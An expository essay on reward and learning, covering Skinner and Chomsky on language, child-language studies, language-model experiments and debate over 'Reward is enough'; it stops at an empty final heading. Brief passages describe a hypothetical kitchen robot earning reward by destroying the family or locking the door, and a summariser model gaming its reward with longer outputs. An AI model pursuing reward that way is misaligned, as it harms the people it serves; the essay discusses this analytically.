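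The researchers call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal took and how strongly its brain had predicted that action. If a mouse turns left on hearing a high tone, and its brain had predicted that turn at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 0.7. Learning from the error strengthens both the prediction and the link between the tone and the turn, whether or not the turn earned water. When the researchers stimulated dopamine in this region as mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice on hearing the same sound.

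This is close to Thorndike's law of exercise and, like that law, it cannot fully explain learning, because an animal that learned only from its own repetitions would entrench mistakes as readily as correct choices. The paper's modelling and experiments confirm that action prediction errors cannot produce reward-guided learning by themselves. In the paper's account, errors in predicting reward first lead the mouse to the correct choice, and action prediction errors then make that choice stable. Such a mechanism might also explain why Adams's rats, after earning 500 pellets by pressing a lever, kept pressing it when they no longer wanted the pellets.

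## Studies of how children acquire language

Researchers cannot control every reward a child receives while learning to talk, the way they can for a rat in a maze. Children learn over several years among people who answer them, smile at them, misunderstand them and sometimes correct them, and it would be unethical to raise a child without any of this. The evidence therefore comes mostly from recordings of families at home, short laboratory experiments and, more recently, computer models. A dispute between Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky prompted much of this research.

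### Skinner's account of speech

In his 1957 book on language, Skinner tried to explain speech by the principles he had used to explain lever pressing. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2024), a series of extracts from the book, describes how he thought children begin to speak. A baby makes sounds with little pattern, and the people around it reinforce only some of them. The sounds gradually take on forms that get results in that community. This is shaping, the same process used to train the bowling pigeon.

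On this view, speech differs from other behaviour in how it is rewarded. A thirsty child can get water directly by reaching a cup, but saying "water" works only if somebody responds. In a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner therefore first defined verbal behaviour as behaviour reinforced through other people. He later added that the listener must have learned to respond in ways that reinforce speakers.

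Skinner classified utterances by what leads a speaker to produce them rather than by their grammar. A summary from the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) lists six elementary types. One is the mand, such as "pass the salt". A particular result has reinforced it in the past, and a speaker is most likely to produce it when that result is lacking. Another is the tact, which an object or event prompts, as when someone sees a fox and says "fox". Skinner explained grammar by a further kind of response, the autoclitic, which arranges and qualifies the others.

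### Chomsky's objections

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted that Skinner's terms were clear in the laboratory, where a reinforcer is something like a food pellet. He argued that Skinner's account covers almost no speech if the terms keep their laboratory meanings, and only renames everyday ideas such as wanting, liking and meaning if we use them more loosely.

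Chomsky's main example was "reinforcement." In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's site, Skinner suggests that a child alone in the nursery may reinforce its own babbling when it makes sounds it has heard from others. He also thought that an audience centuries in the future could reinforce a writer. Chomsky objected that in many of Skinner's cases the reinforcer never reaches the person, and in some it doesn't exist. If we are told that someone plays a piece of music because playing it is reinforcing, we learn only that they like it.

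Skinner defined a reinforcer as whatever strengthens the response it follows. This makes his theory circular, unlike that of Thorndike, who identified satisfying things independently of learning. If a child watches an adult use a comb and then tries it without instruction, a follower of Skinner can say that the child found combing reinforcing, and can say the same of anything else the child learns. Chomsky concluded that no conceivable result, including those of the latent learning experiments, could count against Skinner's claim that children need reinforcement to learn language.

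He made a similar complaint about "stimulus". Someone looking at a painting may say "Dutch", which Skinner attributed to subtle properties of the painting. But the person might have said that it was hanging too low or that it clashed with the wallpaper. We would learn which property was responsible only by hearing the answer, so an account like this cannot predict what anyone will say.

Chomsky also argued that people understand sentences for which they have never been rewarded. Adults reading a newspaper constantly meet sentences unlike any they have seen, yet they understand them and notice misprints. Children can similarly add the right endings to words that are new to them. In a 1958 experiment, Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then a drawing of two. Children as young as four knew that these were "wugs", a word no one could have rewarded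 them for using.

Skinner could reply that learners generalise. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a red disc will also peck at an orange one, and he never held that someone must reward each sentence separately. On his account, a speaker who says "Sam rented a leaky boat" starts with responses to the situation, such as *rent*, *boat*, *leak* and *Sam*, then orders them and adds the grammar through further responses called autoclitics. Chomsky answered that new sentences do not resemble old ones in any simple way. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" differ in structure, which shows when we replace "can be" with "is" or "are". Struggling artists *are* a nuisance but marking papers *is* one, so a learner who generalised from the visible word pattern would get one of them wrong.

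The argument from new sentences suggests that the hard part of learning a language is working out which new sentences are like the old ones, and a reward for an old sentence gives very little information about that. Reinforcement could still play a role.

### The behaviourists' defence

Skinner never answered the review. In a later lecture that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he admitted he had probably been shirking a responsibility and said he was glad Kenneth MacCorquodale had now replied for him. MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl had earlier watched hungry rats learn to avoid blind alleys in an empty maze.

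In his 1970 reply to Chomsky, MacCorquodale argued that Skinner's claim that laws found in simpler behaviour also govern speech was a hypothesis, and that it was not empty just because nobody had yet tested it properly. He also thought Chomsky had spent much of his effort criticising a theory Skinner didn't hold, in which a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger. Chomsky had noted that Skinner rejected this theory. MacCorquodale saw no reason why simple processes could not combine to produce behaviour as complex as speech.

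In 1950 Meehl had already proposed a test that avoids the circular definition, much like Thorndike's: whatever strengthens one response should also strengthen others. Approval passes this test to some extent. Chomsky himself mentioned several dozen experiments in which an experimenter said "good" or "right" after, for example, each plural noun. In most of them, people then produced more of whatever had been approved, usually without realising why. But these people already knew how to form plurals, so the approval changed how often they used them and didn't teach them any grammar.

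Later behaviourists, notably David Palmer, developed Skinner's remark about the child alone in the nursery. On Palmer's account, a child first becomes familiar with the speech of its community as a listener. The child then finds it rewarding to hear its own speech match what it has heard, so no adult has to provide rewards. Mark Sundberg and colleagues tested a related idea in 1996. An adult made a sound that a child did not normally use while tickling the child or doing something else the child enjoyed. Children later made the sound more often, though nobody had rewarded them for making it. Later attempts to reproduce this effect had mixed results, but the experiment gives the idea of self-reinforcement some testable content, because the researchers could tell beforehand what a child enjoyed.

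In the most plausible version of Skinner's theory, the child's reward is the enjoyment of matching the speech of its community. This gives reward a smaller role, because the child must first learn what that speech is like, which it does by listening. Reward then helps the child to practise, much as food gave Tolman's rats a reason to use a route they already knew.

### Do parents reward good grammar?

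In 1959 Chomsky assumed that children build a grammar from sentences and "nonsentences", by which he meant the community's corrections. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970), in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech*, looked for such corrections in recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They compared what the children said just before a parent approved, as in "that's right", with what the children said just before a parent disagreed.

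The approved sentences were no more grammatical than the others, because the parents were responding to whether the child was right about the facts. When Eve said of her mother "he a girl", her mother agreed. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", a grammatical sentence, her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse. If parental approval shaped speech directly, we would expect children to grow up truthful but with poor grammar. Brown and Hanlon also found that parents seemed to understand well-formed and badly formed versions of the same kinds of sentence about equally well, so success in communicating didn't reward grammar either.

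Brown and Hanlon studied only three children and looked mainly at open approval and disapproval. In the 1980s other researchers found subtler differences in how parents responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues reported in 1984 that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 20% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often correcting the error, and about 12% of the grammatical ones.

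Gary Marcus (1993), in *Negative Evidence in Language Acquisition*, argued that differences of this size are too unreliable to teach grammar. The 1984 figures show why. Suppose a child has no idea whether a sentence is grammatical and uses only the fact that its mother did or did not repeat it. A repetition multiplies the odds that the sentence is wrong by 0.20 / 0.12, or about 1.67, and a lack of repetition multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.88, or about 0.91. If the child says a bad sentence ten times, it can expect two repetitions, and the odds become

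1.67² × 0.91⁸ ≈ 1.3

or 1.3 to 1. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the child would have to say the same bad sentence about 180 times. The answer depends on the study and on how sure the child needs to be, but Marcus's own estimate was that a child would need more than 85 repetitions. He added that no kind of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error.

The calculation somewhat understates the child's chances of learning from replies, because children make many errors of the same kind. A child who says "goed" probably also says "comed" and "runned", and could combine the evidence from replies to all of them. It might not take long to collect 180 replies that way. But the child would first have to recognise that these errors were of one kind, and it couldn't learn that from the mother's reaction alone.

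### Replies that contain the correct form

The calculation leaves out the fact that a mother who repeats a sentence with the error corrected also tells the child what it should have said. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003), in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence*, studied such replies in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French. If a child says "I goed to the park", for example, a parent might check, "Oh, you went to the park?" The parent has kept the child's meaning and corrected one word, so the child can work out both that it made an error and where.

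Adults reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates, and did so more often for younger children. The children seemed to pay attention, since they sometimes repeated the corrected form in their next turn, and they objected when an adult had misunderstood them. This shows that they took in the reply, but not that they learned the form permanently.

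A reformulation gives the child a correct example and need not contain any reward. The two can even conflict. If a child says "I goed to the park" and a parent warmly replies "Yes, you went to the park!", the parent is rewarding a sentence that contains an error. A child who treated the warmth as a score for its grammar would keep saying "goed", whereas a child who compared the two sentences would learn "went". In Sutton and Barto's terms, the child learns the correct form from the instruction in the reply rather than the evaluation.

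Hearing the correct form seems to help children most straight after they make an error. In a 1997 experiment, Matthew Saxton taught 36 children, aged about five, invented verbs with irregular past tenses. The children were more likely to use the right form if an adult had said it immediately after their mistake than if they had heard it in ordinary conversation. In both cases they heard the correct form and got no prize, so the contrast with their own attempt was probably what helped.

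The evidence for reward is better at an earlier stage, when babies babble. In *Social Interaction Shapes Babbling* (2003), Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West studied 30 infants of about eight months playing near their mothers. The researchers told half the mothers to smile, move closer and touch the baby just after it made a sound. The other mothers did the same things equally often, but on a schedule taken from the first group, so their responses did not depend on what their own babies did. Only the infants whose mothers responded to their sounds began to babble in a more speech-like way, with clearer syllables and fuller use of the voice.

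The mothers' responses were silent, so the infants had no example to copy. The responses acted as a reward, and the comparison group shows that attention in general was not enough. This result is as close to Skinner's account as any in the field, but it concerns only the sounds of babbling over a session of about half an hour, not grammar.

In a 2008 follow-up by Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade, mothers spoke to their nine-and-a-half-month-old infants either just after the infants babbled or at unrelated times. The infants who got well-timed replies began to use the sound patterns in their mothers' speech, such as a consonant followed by a vowel, often with different consonants and vowels from their mothers'. The other infants heard similar speech and didn't change. Timing therefore matters even when infants have examples to learn from. This may be because a prompt reply is rewarding, but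 a baby that has just made a sound may also simply be listening more closely to what comes next.

Some children get no reward for speaking because they cannot speak. In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to articulate words but understood English. He could follow complicated instructions and answer questions about a story by nodding. People had no doubt rewarded him for responding appropriately to what they said, but they could not have shaped his speech with rewards. Shaping speech therefore cannot be necessary for learning to understand a language, including its grammar.

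### Two minutes of nonsense syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to find out where one word ends and another begins. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether infants can do this from sound patterns alone. They made up four three-syllable words, such as *bidaku* and *golabu*, and had a speech synthesiser say them in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and with no gaps.

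The only clue to the boundaries was the transitional probability, the chance that one syllable follows another:

P(Y after X) = (number of times X is followed by Y) / (number of times X occurs)

Inside a word, the probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1, since *da* always followed *bi*. At the end of a word it was about 1/3, because any of the other three words could come next.

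The researchers then played single items repeatedly for as long as the infant looked towards the sound. Infants tend to listen longer to what is new to them. The infants in the study listened nearly a second longer, on average, to "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another, than to words. They had already heard the part-words where one word followed another, but less often than the words. The same team repeated the experiment in 1998 with the frequencies equalised and got the same result, so the infants were responding to how reliably the syllables went together.

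This is one of the clearest cases of learning without reward in humans. During the two minutes, the speech continued whatever the infant did, so no response could be rewarded. In the test, looking did bring more sound, but equally for words and part-words. However, the infants had learned only a small part of a very simple language. Its four words, all of equal length, are much easier to find than the words of English, and it had no grammar or meaning.

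### Learning grammar by predicting text

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, extends the same idea much further. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict text, usually by guessing the next word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model according to how much probability it gave to what actually came next. This prediction error does not depend on whether anyone liked the result.

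Models trained in this way write grammatical sentences that do not appear in their training text. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, treat them as a proof of concept that a learner can acquire grammar from the statistics of language, with no reward and no built-in rules of grammar. This settles whether such learning is possible in principle, which Skinner and his critics could only argue about, but it does not show that children learn this way.

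Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, estimate that most children hear no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, while large language models train on about 10 trillion, 100,000 times as many. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children, other conversations, subtitles and books.

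One of the competition's tests gives a model pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks", and measures how often the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Alex Warstadt and colleagues report that the best model in the first competition scored about 85%, roughly level with Llama 2, which was trained on some 2 trillion words and word fragments. The best entry trained on 10 million words scored about 80%.

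So prediction can yield a good deal of grammar from a child-sized amount of language. The comparison still favours the models in some ways. Their text is already divided into words, so they don't have to find word boundaries as Saffran's infants did, and much of it is written language that no toddler would hear. The winning models also went over the same text many times, and in the second competition, entries that used more computation generally did better. In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes through the data. Children, however, have sights, sounds and people to help them make sense of what they hear.

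### Adding a reward for being understood

Children also use language to get things done, so being understood might reward them for speaking well. Brown and Hanlon saw little sign of this in their recordings, but researchers can add such a reward to a model and see what changes. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues first trained a very small model, with under 3 million adjustable values, to predict about 725,000 words of real speech by parents to infants under a year old. This "child" then talked to Google's Gemini, which played the parent and rewarded each of the child's utterances with a score from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand.

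The child model became easier to understand and its utterances became more like those of real children, but its grammar did not improve. Its grouping of nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs had a correlation of 0.35 with the correct grouping both before and after the conversations. On a version of the wug test, it chose the right form for 5 of 11 invented words before and 4 after, which is no better than guessing. It correctly picked the odd word out of sets like *mommy*, *banana*, *baby* 51% of the time before and 52% after, compared with 33% by chance.

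The gain in intelligibility is less certain because Gemini gave both the reward and the final scores. GPT-4's scores for a sample of the same utterances correlated only moderately with Gemini's (0.57). Grammar did not improve, probably because Gemini's instructions allowed it to give a high score to an ungrammatical utterance if the meaning was clear, as an ordinary parent would.

Stöpler and colleagues chose a task in which grammar ought to matter more. A "speaker" model summarised a passage. A fixed "listener" model then answered a question about the passage using only the summary, and the speaker's reward depended on how good the answer was. They first checked that this reward carried some information about grammar. When they scrambled the word order of the passages or deleted parts, the listener's answers got steadily worse.

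Even so, the speaker's grammar never improved. In four runs, a speaker with only about 70 million words and word fragments of pretraining failed to increase its reward at all and was soon producing nonsense. A speaker built on a fully pretrained model did learn to earn more reward, partly by writing longer summaries. The researchers discouraged this by subtracting a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × answer quality − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

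Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much brevity counts. With a high λ, the speaker began to leave out words such as "the" and "of", like a toddler who says "want juice". The reward changed how the model spoke, but the researchers found no measurable gain in its grammar.

These are weak tests of what communication could do for a child. Stöpler and colleagues trained their speaker for only 240 steps, and even before this training it scored little better than chance on the grammar test they used. Still, the less practised model may have had the same trouble that the bowling pigeon had at first, since a model that can barely form a sentence almost never produces anything worth rewarding.

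### The argument that interaction is essential

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues draw a different lesson from language models. They accept that prediction can produce grammar, but they think human language learning also depends on interaction. Listeners often show whether a sentence worked without openly correcting it, for example by nodding or asking "what?" These signals are common in everyday talk, but researchers miss them if they count only explicit corrections.

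Frinsel and colleagues ran three experiments in which people learned an artificial language with a choice of structures, like that between "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book". The participants needed feedback to learn the pattern. Being told they were right helped, and so did being told they were wrong. Feedback still worked when they received it only some of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that evaluation can help people learn grammar. But when a sentence can take only two forms, being told that one is wrong also reveals the right one, so this feedback is more informative than a reward usually is.

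Their own evidence comes from two models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One was trained only to predict text, while the other was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The researchers asked both models to continue phrases such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often choose the wrong verb here because the plural "cats" comes just before it.

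Across nine kinds of sentence, the plain model's scores were essentially uncorrelated with human scores (−0.04), while the scores of the model trained on feedback had a correlation of 0.86. The feedback-trained model matched humans more closely partly because it was less accurate on phrases like "The dog with the cats", where it scored 28%, against 97% for the plain model.

The researchers call these results preliminary, and they don't think feedback causes the same mistakes in people. They suggest that the errors were already in the training text and that feedback made the model more likely to produce them. If so, the reward changed the model's performance more than its knowledge. The comparison also may not isolate the effect of feedback, because the second model descended from a newer base model whose training included computer code, according to OpenAI's published list of its models.

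A parent who answers a child's question, names what the child is pointing at or rephrases the child's sentence is giving the child information as well as any reward. Interaction could therefore be essential to learning a language even if children learned nothing about grammar from the pleasure of getting a reply.

### Reward and innate grammar

Chomsky's 1959 review was more cautious about whether grammar is innate than many readers thought. He listed reinforcement among the important factors in learning a language, along with observation, curiosity and imitation. He wrote that the child's special ability to process what it hears might be largely innate, or might come from learning or from the maturing of the nervous system. He did suggest that human beings are somehow designed to learn grammars, and in a preface to a 1967 reprint he said he would by then make this suggestion less hesitantly.

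Concluding that grammar is innate because parents don't teach it by reward requires a further argument. The best-known one uses a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Suppose a child hears "good", "very good" and "very very good", and has to decide whether its language limits the number of "very"s. If the child wrongly guesses that there is no limit, a single correction would reveal the mistake, but the sentences it hears never will, because its guess allows them all. If it always assumes that the longest phrase it has heard sets the limit, it will never learn a language with no limit. Gold showed that without corrections, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed across a range of languages this wide. Proponents of the argument conclude that if parents don't correct grammar, children must be born expecting a narrower range.

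Chouinard and Clark's findings weaken the premise that children get no corrections. The theorem also sets a very demanding standard, since the learner must succeed whatever order the sentences come in and gets no help from how often they occur. Real children can learn from what they don't hear. Suppose people would use a certain construction on one in every thousand suitable occasions if it were allowed. The chance of not hearing it on 5,000 such occasions would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A child who still hasn't heard it has good reason to think it is wrong, even though nobody has punished anyone for saying it. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner using probabilities in this way can learn a broad class of grammars from correct sentences alone.

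Language models are further evidence that the step is unsafe, because they learn grammar with neither reward nor inborn rules for language. But they do have built-in tendencies. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite Kallini and colleagues, who found that models learn English more easily than "impossible" languages with patterns that no human language has. Any learner has to favour some patterns over others, and the disagreement is about whether the child's preferences are specific to language.

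None of these studies shows that children lack an innate grammar. Children still learn from far less language than most models do, and without reading it over and over. They must have some advantage, which could be an innate grammar, but could just as easily be a better general ability to learn or the chance to see what people are talking about.

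## The theoretical case that reward is enough, and the replies

Language models show that a learner can acquire grammar without reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that a capable enough agent could also acquire grammar, and every other ability, by pursuing reward alone. All four authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. David Silver had led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

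### The kitchen robot

One of their main examples is a robot whose reward is a person's occasional rating of how clean a kitchen is. To keep its reward high, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they are. It also has to understand language, because what people say may help it predict a mess, and it needs enough social skill to persuade young children to make less mess. A robot that earned as much reward as possible would therefore have all these abilities, although nobody had rewarded it for any of them.

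The general argument is that in a complicated environment, even a simple reward is hard to earn, and earning a lot of it takes many abilities. The behaviour that earns the most reward must therefore display those abilities. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might study the tides, recruit helpers and found a company to gather pebbles.

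A designer could induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues exclude this case because they want to show that abilities arise from rewards that were not designed to produce them. Xu's and Stöpler's teams used an indirect reward of this kind when they rewarded their language models for being understood. The models' grammar did not improve, though both tests were small.

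The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero became good at all of them and found openings new to human players. But Go is a favourable case, because AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed and had the exact rules from the start, which it used to look ahead. It never had to learn what each move leads to, which is a large part of what an animal learns about its world.

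The paper's main hypothesis is about what reward-maximising behaviour would look like, however the agent acquired it. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a rich environment will in practice develop these abilities. They don't guarantee how much experience it would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments.

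### Language and imitation

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to predict text have made great progress, but they doubt that prediction alone can produce language in full. People combine speech with gestures and other actions, and they use it to get results, as when a salesperson adjusts a pitch to sell more. A miner and a farmer need to talk about different things. New situations, such as an unfamiliar disease, may also call for uses of language that no collection of text contains.

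"Reward is enough" argues that reward could supply what is missing, because language helps an agent get reward. An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate may eat better. This explains well why an agent would use language, but it explains grammar less well. The parents in Brown and Hanlon's study understood their children's badly formed sentences about as well as the correct ones, so a child could negotiate for food successfully without ever learning to say "went" instead of "goed".

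Programs that imitate usually learn from recordings of a teacher's actions, but a baby watching its mother has no such recording and has to work out how her movements correspond to its own. Silver and colleagues speculate that an agent could learn to do this because watching others helps it earn reward. That may be why children watch adults. But the children who saw Bandura's film learned particular actions from it before anyone offered them juice, so the reward can explain at most why they paid attention.

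### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) gave the position its current form in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI has relied on human text and judgements, that the most useful human data will soon run out, and that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to surpass them in important fields. They propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations.

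Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the results of the agent's actions, which they call grounded rewards. If an expert scores cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can't discover a good recipe that the expert undervalues, but it could if people ate the cakes and reported whether they liked them. For an agent with many users, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns each user's goal into a reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the network would adjust the mixture if the user was dissatisfied.

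Their example of the transition is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how far learning from results can extend what people know, but because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it doesn't show that reward would have been enough without them.

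"Experience" is also broader than "reward". Blodgett's rats learned from experience in a maze with no food. Silver and Sutton want agents to build a world model that predicts the consequences of their actions, and to correct it when its predictions fail. An agent can do much of this without reward, so much of the case for experience would hold even if agents learned very little from reward. In a footnote, though, Silver and Sutton restate the older hypothesis, adding that the environment may include people and that the reward may come from them.

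Both men have since started companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a system that could rediscover language, science and mathematics without pretraining or imitation. In a statement published by NVIDIA, the chipmaker working with the company, Silver said that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know.

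Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and that all learning is continual.

Silver's plan is a much bolder test of whether reward is enough than AlphaProof, because it leaves out the human data. But Huang and Lin say the agent will live in "a world built to teach it". The people who build that world will decide what the agent encounters and in what order, much as Skinner's team chose the steps by which a pigeon learned to bowl. An agent that never meets English speakers might invent a language, but it could not learn English, whatever the reward.

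### What an ability is for and how an agent gets it

We can know what an ability is for without knowing how an animal got it. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They accept that the gazelle's knowledge must be innate. Running from lions helps it survive, but it didn't learn to do this from any reward in its own life.

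The kitchen robot argument shows that language would be useful to a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean, and it explains why an agent with language might keep and improve it. It doesn't show that a robot without language would acquire it. Suppose that a robot can make ten different movements at each step, and that it earns its first reward only after making the right twelve in a row. If it moved at random, it would need about a trillion attempts on average, which would take about 32,000 years at one attempt a second.

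Silver and colleagues reply that an effective agent need not learn from reward alone. It can also predict what it will observe, build a model, plan with it, and watch other agents. It can learn which situations tend to precede reward, so that reaching one of them becomes informative in itself. This makes the conjecture much more believable. But most of these methods get their information from something other than reward. Reward then mainly determines what the agent does with that information, which is a view Tolman could have accepted.

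Silver and colleagues argue that prediction isn't enough for intelligence, because an agent could predict what would follow from each action and still have no basis for choosing one. A rat with a perfect map of a maze, for example, has no reason to go anywhere unless it prefers some places to others. Reward can provide that preference. But the argument seems to me to show only that an agent needs some preference, which needn't be a reward that arrives from outside. A fixed goal built in by a designer would also do.

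### The charge of behaviourism

Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, objected in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that a robot can maximize cleanliness without being helpful, because it could keep a kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to add rules, which come from human intelligence, not from the reward. The robot also couldn't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

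This is a strong argument about what we should ask robots to do, but a weaker one against the hypothesis, because a robot that wiped out every source of mess would need a good deal of perception and planning. A milder case is a stronger objection to the hypothesis. If the robot could keep the kitchen spotless by locking the door, it would need neither language nor social skill. Earning a reward requires a particular ability only if there is no easier way to earn it, and that depends on the details of the environment.

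Glukhov also regards the hypothesis as a new form of radical behaviourism, in which stimuli and responses have become states and actions, and reinforcement and punishment have become positive and negative rewards. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this comparison and replied that their agents can build and use an internal state, a record of what has happened. Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied that animals have internal states, but thought an animal's history mattered more. He also notes that Skinner's essay "Selection by Consequences" extends one principle from natural selection to individual learning and culture, as *Reward is enough* does.

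The resemblance is closest on language, since Skinner too explained speech by what it gets other people to do. On learning, the reply from Silver and colleagues is stronger than Glukhov allows, because an agent whose internal state includes a model of its world can pass tests of latent learning that an animal following the law of effect would fail. But the old problem of circularity returns. Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel may be minimising hunger, but add that it would develop similar abilities if it were minimising pain or maximising its offspring. If nearly any reward would produce these abilities, an observer can hardly show that the squirrel is pursuing none of them.

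### Why a brain might need several training signals

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a single reward would train some parts of a brain badly. One of his examples is a young bird that must learn which muscle movements make a good song and also decide when to practise and when to look for food.

Suppose a bird's song scores between 0 and 1, and looking for food is always worth 0.5. If the reward for singing is the song's score, a beginner who scores 0.1 will give up practising and look for food, just when it most needs practice. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the beginner earns 0.9 and keeps practising, but it is also rewarded for singing badly. The solution is to send one signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and another to the part that decides whether to practise. Byrnes cites research by Fee and Goldberg suggesting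 that birds have evolved this arrangement.

His second example is a camper named Ned who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If Ned's whole brain changed to make such a bad experience less likely, he might become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he might also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one. Perception has to be trained on whether it was accurate, because otherwise people will learn to see what they would like to see. Byrnes thinks that early sensory processing in real brains learns purely by prediction, and that several other systems have their own training signals.

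A defender could answer that a person who ignores spiders will get less reward in the long run, because people who can't see spiders get bitten. Likewise, a sufficiently far-sighted bird would practise for the sake of its future songs. Both replies are correct about the best possible behaviour. But a real bird's brain is limited in how it can learn, and Byrnes argues that a single reward is a poor training signal for such a brain. The mouse experiments by Zhong's and Greenstreet's teams support his view of the biology.

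Byrnes expects some people to reply that an agent with several training signals is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one. He doesn't object to that description, but says *Reward is enough* gave him a different impression.

### Curiosity as a hidden reward

Latent learning fits the broadest reading of the hypothesis, because a rat that maps an empty maze may find food there later, so its learning serves future reward. It is a problem only for the view that reward is what makes animals learn. One defence of that view is that the rats were rewarded all along by their own curiosity. Silver and colleagues themselves suggest that animals learn within their lifetimes by maximising an intrinsic reward.

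Suppose an agent gets intrinsic reward for improving its predictions. A rat thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the left arm of a maze leads to a white box. It goes in, finds the white box, and raises its estimate to 0.8. The improvement of 0.3 is its reward, and it may now explore more. But the rat had to change its estimate before it could get the reward, so it learned about the box from its prediction error. This kind of curiosity can determine where an agent goes to learn, but it can't cause the change in prediction that is being rewarded.

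A reward for novelty avoids this order of events, since a strange box may be rewarding before the rat has learned anything about it. The claim can still be refuted if its defenders say in advance what counts as novel and what the reward should strengthen. If the reward works by strengthening actions, animals should learn little when they have no action to strengthen. Brogden's dogs had no such action when they learned from a bell and a light, nor did Saffran's infants when they learned from nonsense syllables, and this counts heavily against the claim. A defender could reply that noticing a pattern is a rewarded act, but without independent evidence of the reward, this would be as circular as Skinner's definition of a reinforcer.

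### Evolution as the learner

The other defence is that reward can operate over evolutionary time. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, which natural selection has maximised over many generations. On this view, animals can learn without being rewarded in their lifetimes because their brains evolved through selection for this broader kind of reward.

Byrnes replies that the hypothesis is trivial if it is about evolution, because everyone who accepts evolution already agrees that selection for reproductive success produced perception and language. If the hypothesis is about what an animal learns from dopamine and reward during its own life, the claim is new, but he thinks it is mostly false.

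The evolutionary version also changes who is learning, because reinforcement changes an individual, whereas natural selection changes which genes are common in later generations. A mouse in a labyrinth cannot learn which turn was right from how many grandchildren it eventually has. Offspring are few and come late, so selection should favour brains that can learn from more frequent and more detailed signals, including the sight of what lies round the next corner. This is a reason to expect latent learning within a lifetime.

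An engineer who relies on the comparison has to either imitate evolution, by testing huge numbers of agents and keeping those that earn the most reward, or build a single agent that learns from reward as it goes. Humans are proof only that the first approach can work, given enough time and enough lives, because a human baby starts with what it inherited from evolution. Silver and colleagues say that artificial agents can get their innate knowledge from their designers. This is practical, but it means that part of what the agent knows didn't come from reward.

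### Which goals a reward can express

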